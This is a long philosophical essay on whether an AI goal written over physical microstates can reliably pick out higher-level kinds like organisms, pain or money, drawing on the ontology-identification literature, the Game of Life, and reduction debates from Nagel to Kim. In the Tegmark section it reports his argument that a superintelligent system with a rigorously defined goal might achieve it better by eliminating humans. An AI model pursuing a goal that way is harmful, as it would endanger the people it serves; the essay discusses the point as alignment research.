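# Can a goal written at the level of physics reliably track higher-level kinds?

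## The question and the terms it needs

A designer can write a goal for an automated system as a mathematical function that takes the physical state of the world and returns a number. The system then acts to make that number as high as it can. Suppose the designer wants the system to protect living things, but the function's only input is a list of where every particle is and how it is moving. The list includes the particles in a pond full of frogs, but no entry is labeled "frog". The designer has to specify, in terms of particles alone, which arrangements are alive.

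One could try to track living things by counting DNA molecules. But the count goes up when someone fills a freezer with DNA samples, which are not alive, and it stays at zero for an organism on another planet that does not use DNA. A better function may exist, but it is not obvious that anyone could find it, or that it would still pick out living things once a powerful system was trying to increase its value.

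### Terms

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. A chess program's utility function might give 1 to a win, 0 to a loss and ½ to a draw. A microstate is a complete description of a system in the basic terms of a physical theory. For a box of gas in classical mechanics, it is the position and velocity of every molecule. A physical goal is a utility function that takes only microstates, or histories of microstates, as input. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the easy case of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a set temperature, stated in terms of how the atoms there move.

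A higher-level kind is a category, such as organism, pain or money, that is not among the basic terms of physics. The laws of physics also do not specify where members of such a kind are found. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) starts from the observation that these laws are the same where there is a human being and where there is none.

A coarse-graining is a rule that sorts many microstates into fewer, larger classes. Temperature, for example, groups together all arrangements of gas molecules that have the same average energy of motion. Any physical goal is a coarse-graining, because it groups together all microstates that it assigns the same number. The designer needs the boundaries between those classes to match the boundaries of the kind. The goal then tracks the kind, meaning that it responds to all and only the kind's members, including those nobody has yet encountered.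 The DNA count fails to do this because it wrongly includes the freezer and wrongly omits the organism without DNA.

The usual reason to expect the boundaries to match is supervenience. Higher-level facts supervene on physical facts if the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the physical facts do. For example, a pond cannot go from holding live frogs to holding dead ones while every particle in it stays as it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* describes a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The two canvases match in every microphysical detail, but only one is an El Greco, so being an El Greco does not supervene on the present state of the canvas. It can still supervene on the whole physical history, which includes the painter. This is why the definition of a physical goal above allows histories as inputs, and why a goal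 for some kinds will have to take as input much more than the object in question.

Supervenience means that the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the microstate differs, but it gives no rule for working them out from the microstate. Reduction would give such a rule. Reduction means deriving the laws or facts of a higher-level science from those of a lower-level one, as physicists derive the laws of heat from the mechanics of molecules. On the standard account, from the philosopher Ernest Nagel, when the two theories have different vocabularies the derivation needs bridge laws, statements that link a term of one theory to a term of the other. Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories* sets out Nagel's own example, which links temperature to the mean kinetic energy of particles.

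Philosophers usually write a bridge law as an "if and only if" statement. A bridge law for "organism" would read "something is an organism if and only if its particles meet condition C", but the designer doesn't have condition C. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, Nagel allowed that a bridge law might express a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. A designer could adopt a convention for the word "organism", but if it leaves out frogs, a system that relies on it won't protect them. If the bridge law is instead a factual claim, it could turn out to be false after the system is already running.

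The realizer of an instance of a kind is the physical arrangement that makes up that instance. A kind is multiply realizable if its realizers can be physically very different. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of software. Computers with quite different hardware can all carry out "copy", though no single physical process occurs in all of them. People usually define such a kind by its role, meaning what it does rather than what it consists of.

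### Three questions in one

"Can a physical goal track a higher-level kind?" runs together three questions, and the answers can come apart.

- Existence: is there any function of the microstate that responds to all and only the members of the kind?
- Specification: can anyone write that function down, or find it by some other means?
- Stability: does the function still track the kind when physicists revise their physics, or when a system acts on the goal and pushes the world into states that nobody had in mind?

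Proving that such a function exists may be of little use to the designer. The function could in principle be a table with a number beside every microstate, but Tegmark (2014) estimates in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that there are more than a googolplex of particle arrangements to score, so nobody will ever fill in the table. A function that correctly sorts every arrangement now on Earth can also fail on arrangements that exist only because a system searched for high scores.

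Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses an imagined AI agent that makes diamonds to distinguish two kinds of ignorance. The programmers may not know what a thing ultimately consists of, or they may know this and still be unable to locate the thing in the agent's model of the world. The first kind mostly threatens stability, since later physics may replace the terms in which the programmers wrote the goal. The second is a problem of specification, and it would remain even if physics were complete.

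### A world whose physics is completely known

It helps to have a world in which nobody can blame a failure on incomplete physics. The mathematician John Conway devised one in 1970, the Game of Life, and Gardner (1970) introduced it to the public in *Scientific American*. Life takes place on an endless square grid. Each cell is either live or dead, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time moves in steps, or ticks, and all cells change at once. Write N for the number of live neighbours a cell has now. Then

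- a cell is live at the next tick if N = 3, or if N = 2 and the cell is live already;
- otherwise it is dead at the next tick.

A microstate is a list of which cells are live, and the rule determines everything that happens afterwards. *Reductionism, emergence, and levels of abstractions* (2007) therefore treats the rule as the counterpart of the fundamental laws of our universe.

The best-known higher-level kind in this world is the glider, a cluster of five live cells. Left alone, it passes through four phases and, as *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) describes, is back in its original shape after four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. Here are the phases of a glider heading down and to the right, with live cells as #:

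```
.#.    #.#    ..#    #..
..#    .##    #.#    .##
###    .#.    .##    ##.
```

A glider can head in four directions and has four phases, which gives 16 patterns. Counting by shape gives the same total. LifeWiki, a reference site kept by Life enthusiasts, notes that the four phases have only two different shapes (in the drawing, the third phase is a mirror image of the first, and the fourth of the second), and that each shape can lie on the grid in eight ways when turned and flipped.

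The list needs one further condition, that the cells around the pattern are dead. A glider keeps going as a single thing only "on an otherwise empty board", in the words of *Cellular automata and self-organized criticality*, and a stray live cell beside it can destroy it at the next tick. An empty border two cells wide guarantees the next phase, because no influence in Life travels faster than one cell per tick. A longer guarantee needs a wider border. A physical goal for gliders can then be written as a function that counts the places on the board where one of the sixteen patterns sits inside an empty border.

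Even here, someone can ask whether the list captures what a glider is. Steinhart (2012), in *Ontology in the Game of Life*, tries seven definitions, all built up from cells. A region with the right outline is not enough, because its cells might be dead. Five live cells in the right places at one moment are not enough either, because a glider lasts through time. Steinhart's final definition is a chain of such clusters in which each follows from the one before by the rule of Life and the shapes repeat in a fixed cycle. Steinhart counts two clusters as the same shape only if one can be slid across the grid to match the other, so the sixteen patterns become sixteen shapes in four cycles, one per direction. Both the definition and the list use only cells, but the definition applies to histories and the list to single moments, so a glider-shaped cluster that is about to be hit would be classified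 differently under each.

"Working computer" is also a kind in this world, but many different patterns of cells belong to it. *Structure and computability of preimages in the Game of Life* (Salo and Törmä, 2023) restates the well-known result that Life is computationally universal, meaning that it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Builders use streams of gliders as signals and make logic gates by letting the streams collide. They can choose from many glider guns, which are patterns that produce gliders at regular intervals. No gun was known until late 1970, but Rennard's *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life* reports that hundreds of different ones were found in the next quarter-century. Computers built around different guns have the same role, but their live cells are in different places and their timing differs.

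No finite list of patterns can cover every computer in Life. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) shows snapshots of a board on which a large block of cells behaves as a single cell of Life, so that many such blocks side by side run Life on a bigger scale. Replacing each cell of any computer in Life with such a block produces a new computer, far larger and slower, and the replacement can be repeated without end. The snapshots also show spaceships (patterns that travel as gliders do) made of these blocks crossing the board. A glider built this way would be missing from the list of sixteen. Whether it should be on the list depends on whether "glider" means a certain five cells or anything that plays the same role.

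Suppose next that a designer cares about what patterns will do. A pattern emits a glider if, at some tick, a glider is heading out into the empty board with nothing in its way. No procedure can decide, for every pattern, whether it will ever emit one. For any computer program, one can build a pattern in Life that runs the program, fires a glider outward if the program ever stops, and otherwise lets none escape. A procedure that could determine which patterns emit gliders could therefore determine which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs. *Emergence Explained* uses the same argument to show that no procedure can decide whether a pattern ever settles down, and *Explaining Emergence* (2023) gives the corresponding result for whether a pattern dies out.

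The set of glider-emitting patterns is still well defined. Each pattern either emits a glider at some tick or never does, so there is a function that returns 1 for the emitters and 0 for the rest, and the definition in the last paragraph specifies it. However, no method can compute its value for every pattern. This result depends on there being no time limit. Anyone can find out whether a pattern emits a glider within a million ticks by running it for that long. Even without a time limit, proofs can settle the question for many particular patterns. But a goal that refers to the whole future of the world, as "protect living things" may well do, cannot count on having either a time limit or a proof.

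Other questions about patterns can also stay open for decades even when the physics is completely known. Gan, Li and Zhu studied the configurations that can still appear however long a Life board has been running. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared* (2026), published 56 years after Life's rule became public, they proved that two particular finite patterns can each appear in such a configuration but never both in the same one, however far apart they are.

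### The positions, and who holds the debate

There are four common positions on this question. The first is that a physical goal can pick out any higher-level kind, because every member is some arrangement of matter and a function can pick out any set of arrangements. The second, based on multiple realizability, is that it cannot, because the realizers of an interesting kind share no physical property that could be used to specify the kind. The third is that higher-level kinds are patterns in the physics itself, which a suitable analysis can find without a list of members. The fourth is that a designer should not write the goal in physical terms at all, and should specify kinds through the concepts in a learned model of the world.

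Philosophers of science have argued over the underlying issue since the 1960s. Nagel published his main statement of the theory of reduction in 1961. In 1967 Hilary Putnam replied to the reductionists about the mind that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be in states such as hunger or pain. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits him as the first to argue that mental states are multiply realizable. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the point from psychology to every science other than basic physics. They wanted to know whether physics could take over the explanations of the other sciences, not how to design a goal, so a failed reduction in that debate means a missing explanation.

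AI researchers took up the matter around 2011 for a more practical reason. De Blanc's paper is about what happens to a utility function when an agent replaces its ontology, the basic objects and properties it uses to model the world. Ontology identification became the name for the wider problem of finding what a goal refers to in a model whose form nobody knew when they wrote the goal. The two literatures have had little contact. An exception is Pärnpuu's 2016 philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. Pärnpuu argues that the name covers several problems of very different difficulty, including multiple realizability.

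## The case that a physical goal can fix any higher-level kind

The first position rests on supervenience. If being alive depends only on how particles are arranged and how they got there, then some condition on particles should hold for all living things and nothing else. People who take this position may claim only that such a condition exists. They may go further and claim that someone who knew the physics could state it, or at least work out whether it holds in a given case, but that is much harder to establish.

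### The existence argument

Let K be a higher-level kind that supervenes on microstates. Then if two possible worlds have the same microstate, either both contain a member of K or neither does.

1. Pick any possible microstate m. By supervenience, either every world with that microstate contains a member of K, or none does.
2. Let f(m) = 1 in the first case and f(m) = 0 in the second. Because of step 1, f never has to give two answers for one microstate, so it is a genuine function.
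3. By construction, f returns 1 for all and only the microstates in which K has a member.

For a kind such as "painting by El Greco", m has to be the whole physical history instead of the present state, but the steps of the argument are the same. A function that counts the members of K exists for the same reason.

*Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (Butterfield, 2011) gives a version in words. Joining complete physical descriptions of every possible member of K with "or" produces a definition of K, though an infinitely long one if there are infinitely many ways to belong. The members can be as different as a frog and an organism without DNA, because each gets its own clause. Jaegwon Kim objects that such a disjunction cannot appear in scientific laws, but a designer only needs it to sort cases correctly.

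The premise has to cover possible things as well as actual ones. Butterfield points out that probably no two actual pictures match atom for atom, so it is trivially true that no two actual pictures match physically but differ in beauty. This doesn't help a designer, because a system acting on the goal will produce arrangements that have never existed.

The premise also allows very remote influences. Terence Horgan and Kim complained that if philosophers compare only whole worlds, mental life on Earth could supervene on physics and still depend on a slight shift of one hydrogen atom in deep space. Butterfield agrees with Robert Stalnaker that a definition of materialism need not rule out silly versions of it. The existence argument holds either way, but a designer would much prefer a function that depends only on the contents of the pond to one that depends on every atom in the universe.

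### How little existence gives

A strip of ten cells, each live or dead, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. A yes-or-no function assigns 1 or 0 to each microstate, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions, a number with 309 digits. Any yes-or-no kind that supervenes on the ten cells matches one of these functions exactly, whether the kind is "at least one live cell" or a set of 500 microstates chosen at random.

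Most of the functions have no short description. If descriptions are strings of 0s and 1s, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them have under 1,000 digits, so fewer than one function in 2²⁴ (about 17 million) has a description that short. The others need descriptions almost as long as a table listing all 1,024 answers, and nobody could fill in such a table for the real universe.

The kinds that people care about are not random draws. "Glider" has a short description, and people learn a word like "frog" from a modest number of examples, which would be hard to explain if its boundary were as irregular as a typical function's. The way people learn and use the word "organism" therefore gives some reason to hope that it has a manageable description. Supervenience doesn't guarantee one, since it would hold even if the shortest description were longer than any book.

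### Defining a kind by its role

A role definition can cover many realizers without listing them. The philosopher David Lewis worked out a general method for writing such definitions, and he introduces it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis 1972). A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has used these names before and the detective does not explain them, but the guests can work out what they mean from the story. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, the guests have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

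The same procedure is meant to work for a term like "pain". First collect the platitudes about pain, the things everybody knows about what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Join them into one long sentence, T[pain]. Then replace the word with a variable, which gives T[x], and define pain as the one thing that makes the sentence true:

pain = the x such that T[x]

The last step is empirical. If physiologists find that a certain neural state fills the role, then pain is that neural state. On the usual account of reduction, scientists adopt a bridge law as an extra assumption because it makes their theories simpler. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), Lewis denies that they need to, because a bridge law may follow from the lower-level theory once the higher-level terms are defined by their roles.

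Glider guns in the Game of Life are the best example of the method. A glider gun is a pattern that, left alone on an otherwise empty board, keeps sending out a glider every n ticks, for some n. This definition covers every glider gun, however its cells are arranged, including guns that nobody has built. It is a physical definition because "pattern", "tick" and "glider" are all defined in terms of cells.

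Pain is harder to define in terms of physics. Lewis lets a definition use any term that people already understand, even if they could not analyze it. The platitudes about pain mention sensory stimuli, motor responses and other mental states. Replacing all the mental terms with variables at once removes them from the definition, but it leaves "motor response", which is not a term of physics. The designer has to define that term too, then the terms used in its definition, and so on through biology and chemistry down to physics.

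Butterfield accepts that such a definition takes several successive steps, and he expects each level to divide the kind into further varieties, so that few objects will share a realizer at the lowest level. But he sees no obstacle in principle, and physicists have completed some such reductions. One is the statistical mechanics of isolated systems in equilibrium, which needs a rule for weighting states of equal energy. That rule has a short definition in the terms of classical mechanics. This reduction stays within physics, however, and "motor response" is much further from physical terms.

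Platitudes can also be slightly wrong. If the detective says 11:17 and the right time was 11:37, no one strictly fits the story. Lewis would let the names refer to whoever comes closest to fitting it, if they come near enough, and he grants that this notion is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". A designer would have to turn "near enough" into a number.

If two sets of people fit the story equally well, Lewis's names refer to nobody. For mental states, he allows that different states may fill the same role in different species, or even in different people. A designer could then count a creature as in pain when it is in whatever state fills the role of pain for creatures of its sort, but this definition also needs a physical criterion for the sort.

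### Deducing the facts without a definition

David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argue that the higher-level facts follow from physics even where nobody can supply a definition. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, defend an a priori entailment. This means that a person could know, without any further observation, that if a certain full description of the world is true then so are ordinary statements such as "water covers much of this planet" and "there are many living beings". The description has four parts:

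- P is the complete microphysical truth, including the laws.
- Q is the complete truth about what every conscious subject's experiences are like.
- T is the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require. Without it, the description would leave open whether there are also angels.
- I is a "you are here" marker, which picks out the person and the time.

Their evidence that this does not require definitions comes from a case in the theory of knowledge. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Most readers see at once that Smith's belief in this conclusion is true and justified but is not knowledge. They need no further facts to see this, nor a definition of knowledge, which philosophers had by then spent four decades failing to find.

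Chalmers and Jackson argue for the entailment in two steps. First, facts about where the particles are and how they move entail facts about the shape, mass, motion and composition of large objects, since this is only a change of scale. Together with Q, they also entail how each object looks and feels to observers. Second, Chalmers and Jackson find nothing else that anyone could need in order to tell whether something is water, or is alive. They imagine a person with a machine that stores all of P, computes the large-scale structure of any region, and reproduces any experience listed in Q. This person could explore the simulated world and settle every ordinary question about it.

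Q is a problem for a designer because a physical goal can use Q only if physics entails it, and Chalmers and Jackson leave open in this paper whether it does. They add that people apply many everyday concepts, such as "green" and "hot" and plausibly "water" and "tiger", partly by how things appear. If physics does not entail the appearances, it does not entail which things are tigers either. The argument is therefore strongest for kinds that depend on structure and behavior alone, and it offers no support for a physical goal about experiences. Chalmers and Jackson also note that "money" may depend on what people believe and want, which their description does not explicitly include.

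Chalmers and Jackson were replying to Block and Stalnaker (1999), who deny the entailment in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap*. In one of Block and Stalnaker's examples, a woman who does not know that water consists of molecules is given a complete physical theory and a description, in terms of particles, of water boiling. She cannot deduce that the stuff is boiling, because for all she knows the description is of another planet, where the liquid that people call "water" has a different composition. In another example, the physics is the same as ours, but a nonphysical "ghost heat" also does everything that heat does, so heat would not be simply molecular motion. Chalmers and Jackson answer that the woman lacks I and that the ghost heat conflicts with T. Both examples show that P is not enough by itself, which they had already granted.

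Block and Stalnaker also raise a harder objection. People who judge from an armchair what they would call "water" in an imagined case draw on theories and habits of reasoning absorbed from their scientific culture. People with a different background could reasonably judge differently, so the judgment does not come from the concept alone. Chalmers and Jackson reply by considering a background belief such as "the world is simple". People can also apply their concepts to an imagined world that is not simple. Since the belief would be false there, it cannot justify their judgment about that world. At most, it helps explain how they came to have a concept that works this way.

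This answers the point about justification, but it would still matter to a designer if people with different backgrounds ended up with slightly different concepts. "Organism" would then correspond to several functions that classify frogs the same way but differ on things nobody has encountered. Chalmers and Jackson themselves accept that concepts are often indeterminate. Where usage has not settled a case, someone has to choose. For example, when doctors found that several diseases lay behind the syndrome they called rheumatism, the word came to stand for the syndrome. On one reading of the case, they could just as reasonably have kept it for the most common of the diseases.

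Later critics question the ability that the argument relies on. *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2011) traces the argument to a contested view of what it takes to possess a concept like "water". *Blocking the A Priori Passage* argues that a person could infer facts about water from facts about particles only by using principles that link the two levels, and that Chalmers and Jackson cannot account for these principles without making their thesis trivial. The same objection has a practical version for a designer. Even if the entailment holds, the reasoner who draws the conclusion is idealized, with unlimited memory and the concept of an organism already in hand, and the designer's function has to work without that reasoner.

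### Determination without definability

A theorem that Evert Beth proved in 1953 also seems to lead directly from supervenience to a finite definition. It applies to first-order theories, which generalize over objects ("every particle") but not over properties or sets of objects. A model of a theory is a structure in which all the theory's sentences are true. Suppose a first-order theory contains the vocabulary of physics and the word "organism", and that any two of its models with the same objects and the same interpretation of every physical term also have the same organisms. Beth's theorem then implies that some finite formula in purely physical terms is provably equivalent to "organism" within the theory.

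This is far better than an infinitely long list, but the theorem sets no limit on the length of the formula. Butterfield remarks that if a definition may be "a billion pages long", nobody can be sure that there isn't one. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, suggests that a definition too unwieldy for any bounded agent to use is little threat to opponents of reduction. By the same reasoning, such a definition would be of little use to a designer.

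Beth's theorem also does not apply to every case of supervenience. *Physicalism* (Hellman and Thompson 1975) argues that the physical facts can determine a property even though no formula in physical language defines it. Any first-order theory that includes arithmetic has unintended models, with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Hellman and Thompson exclude these models because they do not represent real scientific possibilities. Beth's theorem holds only for the full set of models of a first-order theory, and the models that remain are not the full set for any such theory.

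In 1977 the two philosophers gave an example from arithmetic. Every sentence about adding and multiplying whole numbers can be given a code number. The facts about how the ordinary whole numbers add and multiply determine which of these sentences are true, and so which code numbers belong to true sentences. Yet Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly those code numbers. This is consistent with Beth's theorem, because when the unintended models are included again, two models can agree about adding and multiplying but disagree about which codes count as true. Across all the models, then, arithmetic neither determines truth nor defines it.

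It is debatable how much this should worry a designer. Hellman and Thompson's other two examples are a second theorem about arithmetic and a sketch from statistical mechanics, so none of the three concerns anything like an organism. "Undefinable" also means undefinable in a particular language. As van Benthem notes, second-order logic, which generalizes over properties, routinely turns this sort of determination into an explicit definition. It can define truth in arithmetic, although no procedure can compute it. And if there are only finitely many microstates, as on the strip of ten cells, a finite list can define any function, and the only obstacle is the length of the list.

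Supervenience can also hold within each possible world without one definition that works in all of them. *Note on Supervenience and Definability* (Humberstone, 1998) gives an example with three objects, a, b and c. Property G₁ belongs to a and b, and property G₂ belongs to a and c. The theory guarantees only that a third property, F, coincides with either G₁ or G₂. Within any one model, objects that match in G₁ and G₂ also match in F. But F could belong to a and b or to a and c, and G₁ and G₂ don't determine which.

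Humberstone proves that supervenience of this kind, on finitely many properties, yields a finite list of candidate definitions, at least one of which is right in each model. With a single base property G, there are four candidates: F is G, F is not-G, everything is F, or nothing is F. With ten base properties there can be 2¹⁰²⁴, the same number as for the ten cells. A designer who relies on supervenience therefore needs it to hold across worlds, but most of the evidence for it comes from one world.

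### Tegmark's candidates

The physicist Max Tegmark applied this line of thought to the goals of AI systems. In his view, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, leaving quantum effects aside. This is already difficult because there may be no end of time in physics, and an arrangement reached earlier would not usually last. Still, he holds that some functions of the particle arrangement have rigorous definitions. Entropy is one, but a system that maximized it would work toward a uniform, unchanging universe.

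Tegmark then lists five other quantities that a system could maximize and that "appear likely to be rigorously definable" in terms of particles:

- the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*;
- "causal entropy", which Alex Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed as a stand-in for how many future opportunities a system has;
- the AI system's ability to predict the future, as in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent;
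- the computational capacity of the universe;
- the amount of consciousness in the universe, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has argued corresponds to a quantity called integrated information.

His firmest claim, a narrower one, is that among the goals anyone can currently program, only those expressed purely in physical quantities are guaranteed to stay well defined as a system becomes more intelligent. His examples are particle arrangements, energy, entropy and causal entropy. Other goals might turn out to refer to nothing as the system's picture of the world improves, a warning that Tegmark (2017) repeated in *Friendly AI*.

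Tegmark does not think any of this yields a good goal. For example, more consciousness is not obviously better if it means 10 billion people in unbearable suffering instead of 9 billion happy ones. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal that appears "both definable and desirable". He argues that humans are a historical accident and not the optimal solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a superintelligent system with a rigorously defined goal could probably achieve that goal better by eliminating them.

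Two of the five candidates, organisms and consciousness, are higher-level kinds, and Tegmark asserts but does not show that they can be defined in physical terms. He gives no condition on particles that separates *E. coli* from other matter. For consciousness, he cites Tononi's theory but does not derive a function from it. His guarantee covers goals already stated in physical terms, so it would apply to "the fraction of matter in human form" only after someone had specified in terms of particles what counts as a human.

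## The case from multiple realizability that it cannot

Most people who take the second position accept that every organism, pain and payment is a physical thing. But they expect the designer's search for a physical condition to fail because the members of such a kind differ too much physically. Putnam and Fodor developed this argument against Nagel's model of reduction, so its strength depends on what that model requires.

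### Deriving one science from another

The behavior of a dilute gas shows how a derivation in Nagel's model uses a bridge law. Let N molecules with mean kinetic energy E move about in a container of volume V. Mechanics implies that the pressure P on the walls satisfies

PV = ⅔NE

Temperature does not appear in this equation. The bridge law E = (3/2)kT introduces it, where T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. Substituting for E gives PV = NkT, the gas law that experimenters had already found by measurement.

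Fodor (1974) described the general pattern in *Special Sciences*. Let S₁ and S₂ be terms of a higher-level science, and P₁ and P₂ terms of physics.

- (1) S₁x → S₂x, a law of the higher-level science ("S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations")
- (2a) S₁x ⇄ P₁x, a bridge law
- (2b) S₂x ⇄ P₂x, another bridge law
- (3) P₁x → P₂x, a law of physics

To reduce law (1), a scientist must show that (2a), (2b) and (3) are all laws. For Fodor, the natural kinds of a science are roughly the kinds that appear in its laws. Reduction then requires physics to have a natural kind that matches each natural kind of the higher-level science. The match must hold in every case that the laws of nature allow, including cases that never occur.

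### Pain and money

In *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), Putnam considered what it would take to show that pain is a brain state. Someone would have to name a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile, octopus or extraterrestrial, and never in the brain of any physically possible creature that cannot feel pain. A physical goal that tracks pain has to meet the same two conditions, so that it covers every case of pain and nothing else.

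Putnam allowed that evolution might have arrived at a single physical correlate of pain, just as octopuses and mammals separately evolved eyes with almost the same structure from different kinds of cells. But the brain-state theory needs this to happen for every psychological state, so a single failure, perhaps with hunger, would refute it. Putnam thought such a failure overwhelmingly probable. People recognize hunger in an animal by how it behaves, and similar behavior is only weak evidence of similar physical details. It is better evidence of similar functional organization, and Putnam concluded that pain is a functional state, defined by its role. His definition assumes that someone has already specified the physical makeup of the sense organs and motor organs, so a designer would still have to do that for octopuses.

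Fodor's main example is Gresham's law, from economics. According to the law, when two kinds of money have the same face value but one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the more valuable kind and it drops out of circulation. *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?* (Loewer 2009) describes how economists have used the law to explain why Germans hoarded gold in the 1920s, when large quantities of paper money entered the economy.

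To reduce Gresham's law to physics, a physicist would need a bridge law of the form "x is a monetary exchange if and only if x is P". Some exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads), some involve dollar bills, and some involve signing a check. Fodor expects any physical description that covers them all to be "wildly disjunctive", a long string of unrelated conditions joined by "or". He grants that such a description must exist, because each exchange is a physical event. An immortal "econophysicist" could go through them all at the end of time and find a physical predicate that was true of exactly those events. But the econophysicist could establish the match only by going through every case. The predicate would also not cover exchanges that could have taken place but didn't, as a bridge law must.

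Fodor's conclusion leaves physics in charge of every event. He accepts token physicalism, the view that each particular event is a physical event, and rejects the further claim that each kind of event matches a kind in physics. In place of bridge laws he offers bridge statements of the form

Sx ⇄ P₁x or P₂x or … or Pₙx

which may be true without being laws. He counts it in their favor that they explain why the laws of economics and psychology have exceptions. Suppose that nearly every physical form of S₁ leads, by some physical law, to some physical form of S₂, but one form does not. The higher-level law then fails in that one case, even though the laws of physics have no exceptions.

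### What the argument does to a physical goal

A designer could copy Fodor's "or" statement into a goal. Suppose someone in 1974 wants a system to protect people's money, and defines money in the goal by listing the physical forms of coins, banknotes, checks and bank records on magnetic tape. The list might have been complete at the time, but it omits prepaid phone credit and bitcoin. Studying the listed items more closely would not have helped, because no one could predict from the physics of coins and tape what people would later use as money.

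A physicist who examines a few samples of helium finds that every atom has two protons in its nucleus, and can use this to identify helium in any star. A list of the physical forms of money can't be extended this way, because the next item depends on what people will accept as payment. A goal based on such a list will therefore include some things that aren't money as well as omit some that are. When a central bank withdraws a banknote, for example, the note stops being money without any change in the paper, so the goal will still count it.

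The designer is in a worse position than the econophysicist, who writes the list after every exchange has taken place, because the designer has to write the function before the cases it will evaluate exist.

In another way, though, the designer needs less than Nagel's reductionist does, because the physical condition in a goal need not be a natural kind. Fodor gives the example of being transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. No science has laws about this property, so it is not a natural kind, but a designer who knows the tower's coordinates could easily write it into a goal. Fodor's argument that money matches no natural kind of physics does not rule out a physical condition for money that is not a natural kind.

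### Kim's reply from jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different molecular structures. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses jade to argue that multiple realizability has consequences its defenders would not welcome. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found them all green, but later discover that every piece was jadeite. Their records are excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but they contain no evidence about nephrite, so they don't support "jade is green" in the way that observed cases normally support a law. A kind is projectible if finding a feature in some members gives a reason to expect it in the next one. Kim argues that jade is not projectible, and so there are no laws about it.

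Kim blames the "or" in "jadeite or nephrite". If every "or" kind were projectible, it would be far too easy to get evidence for a claim. Block (1996) gives a medical example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose records show that 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis all improved on ibuprofen. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus", so if that were a projectible kind, the records would support the claim that ibuprofen helps everyone who has arthritis or lupus. This claim implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, but the records contain nothing about them.

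Kim then applies this to pain. Nh, Nr and Nm are the physical states that realize pain in humans, reptiles and imaginary Martians. Something is in pain if and only if it is in Nh or Nr or Nm. Fodor denies that this mixed state is a natural kind. But pain occurs in exactly the same cases, and Kim asks why pain should be any less mixed. If both are natural kinds, the bridge law links a kind to a kind, and Fodor's objection to reduction fails. If neither is, there can be no general science of pain. Kim favors the second answer. He thinks people have one concept of pain, as they have one concept of jade, but it may not pick out a single property in nature.

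This would affect how a designer could test a physical criterion. Kim's example of a possible law is that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Even if psychologists confirmed this thoroughly in humans, Kim thinks their results would give no reason to expect it in Martians, whose brains are wired differently. By the same reasoning, passing thousands of tests on humans would give a designer no reason to trust a criterion for pain when applying it to octopuses.

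Kim offers local reductions in place of a general one. A local bridge law has the form "if x is human, then x is in pain if and only if x is in Nh". One objection is that realizers may differ between two people, or within one person after a brain injury. Kim answers that neuroscientists search for species-wide mechanisms because they have good reason to think members of a species are similar enough. If they turned out not to be, the bridge laws would apply to narrower physical structures, in the extreme case to one individual's brain at one time. Local bridge laws would be easiest to get for artificial systems because, as Kim remarks, anyone who builds a system to have certain mental states must give it a physical state for each one to control when that mental state occurs.

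A designer could write a goal as a series of such conditionals, one for each structure. This is better than a list of past cases, because each conditional also covers future cases with that structure. Kim is also willing to replace species with types of physical structure, which helps because "human" is not a term of physics. But the conditionals don't cover structures that nobody has studied. Kim notes that his argument holds even if the list of realizers is open-ended. An open-ended list is a problem for a designer, though, because any structure missing from it may be one the goal should have covered.

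Fodor's 1997 reply to Kim, as Block reports it, mainly distinguishes closed lists from open ones. The list for jade is closed because only jadeite and nephrite could ever be jade. A creature made of silicon might feel pain, even if none ever has, so the list for pain is open. Fodor thinks Kim's argument overlooks this difference. Block replies that the difference helps Kim, since an open list looks even less projectible than a closed one. It doesn't help a designer either, because nobody can finish an open list.

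Fodor also held that the existence of sciences like economics is evidence of reliable regularities among physically diverse things. In a passage Loewer quotes, Fodor admits he doesn't know why there should be such regularities. Loewer finds two views mixed together in positions like Fodor's. On the stronger view, which Loewer attributes to Fodor and rejects as implausible, physics does not settle which higher-level kinds and laws there are. On the weaker view, physics does settle this, but the higher-level sciences use concepts that nobody can translate into physics.

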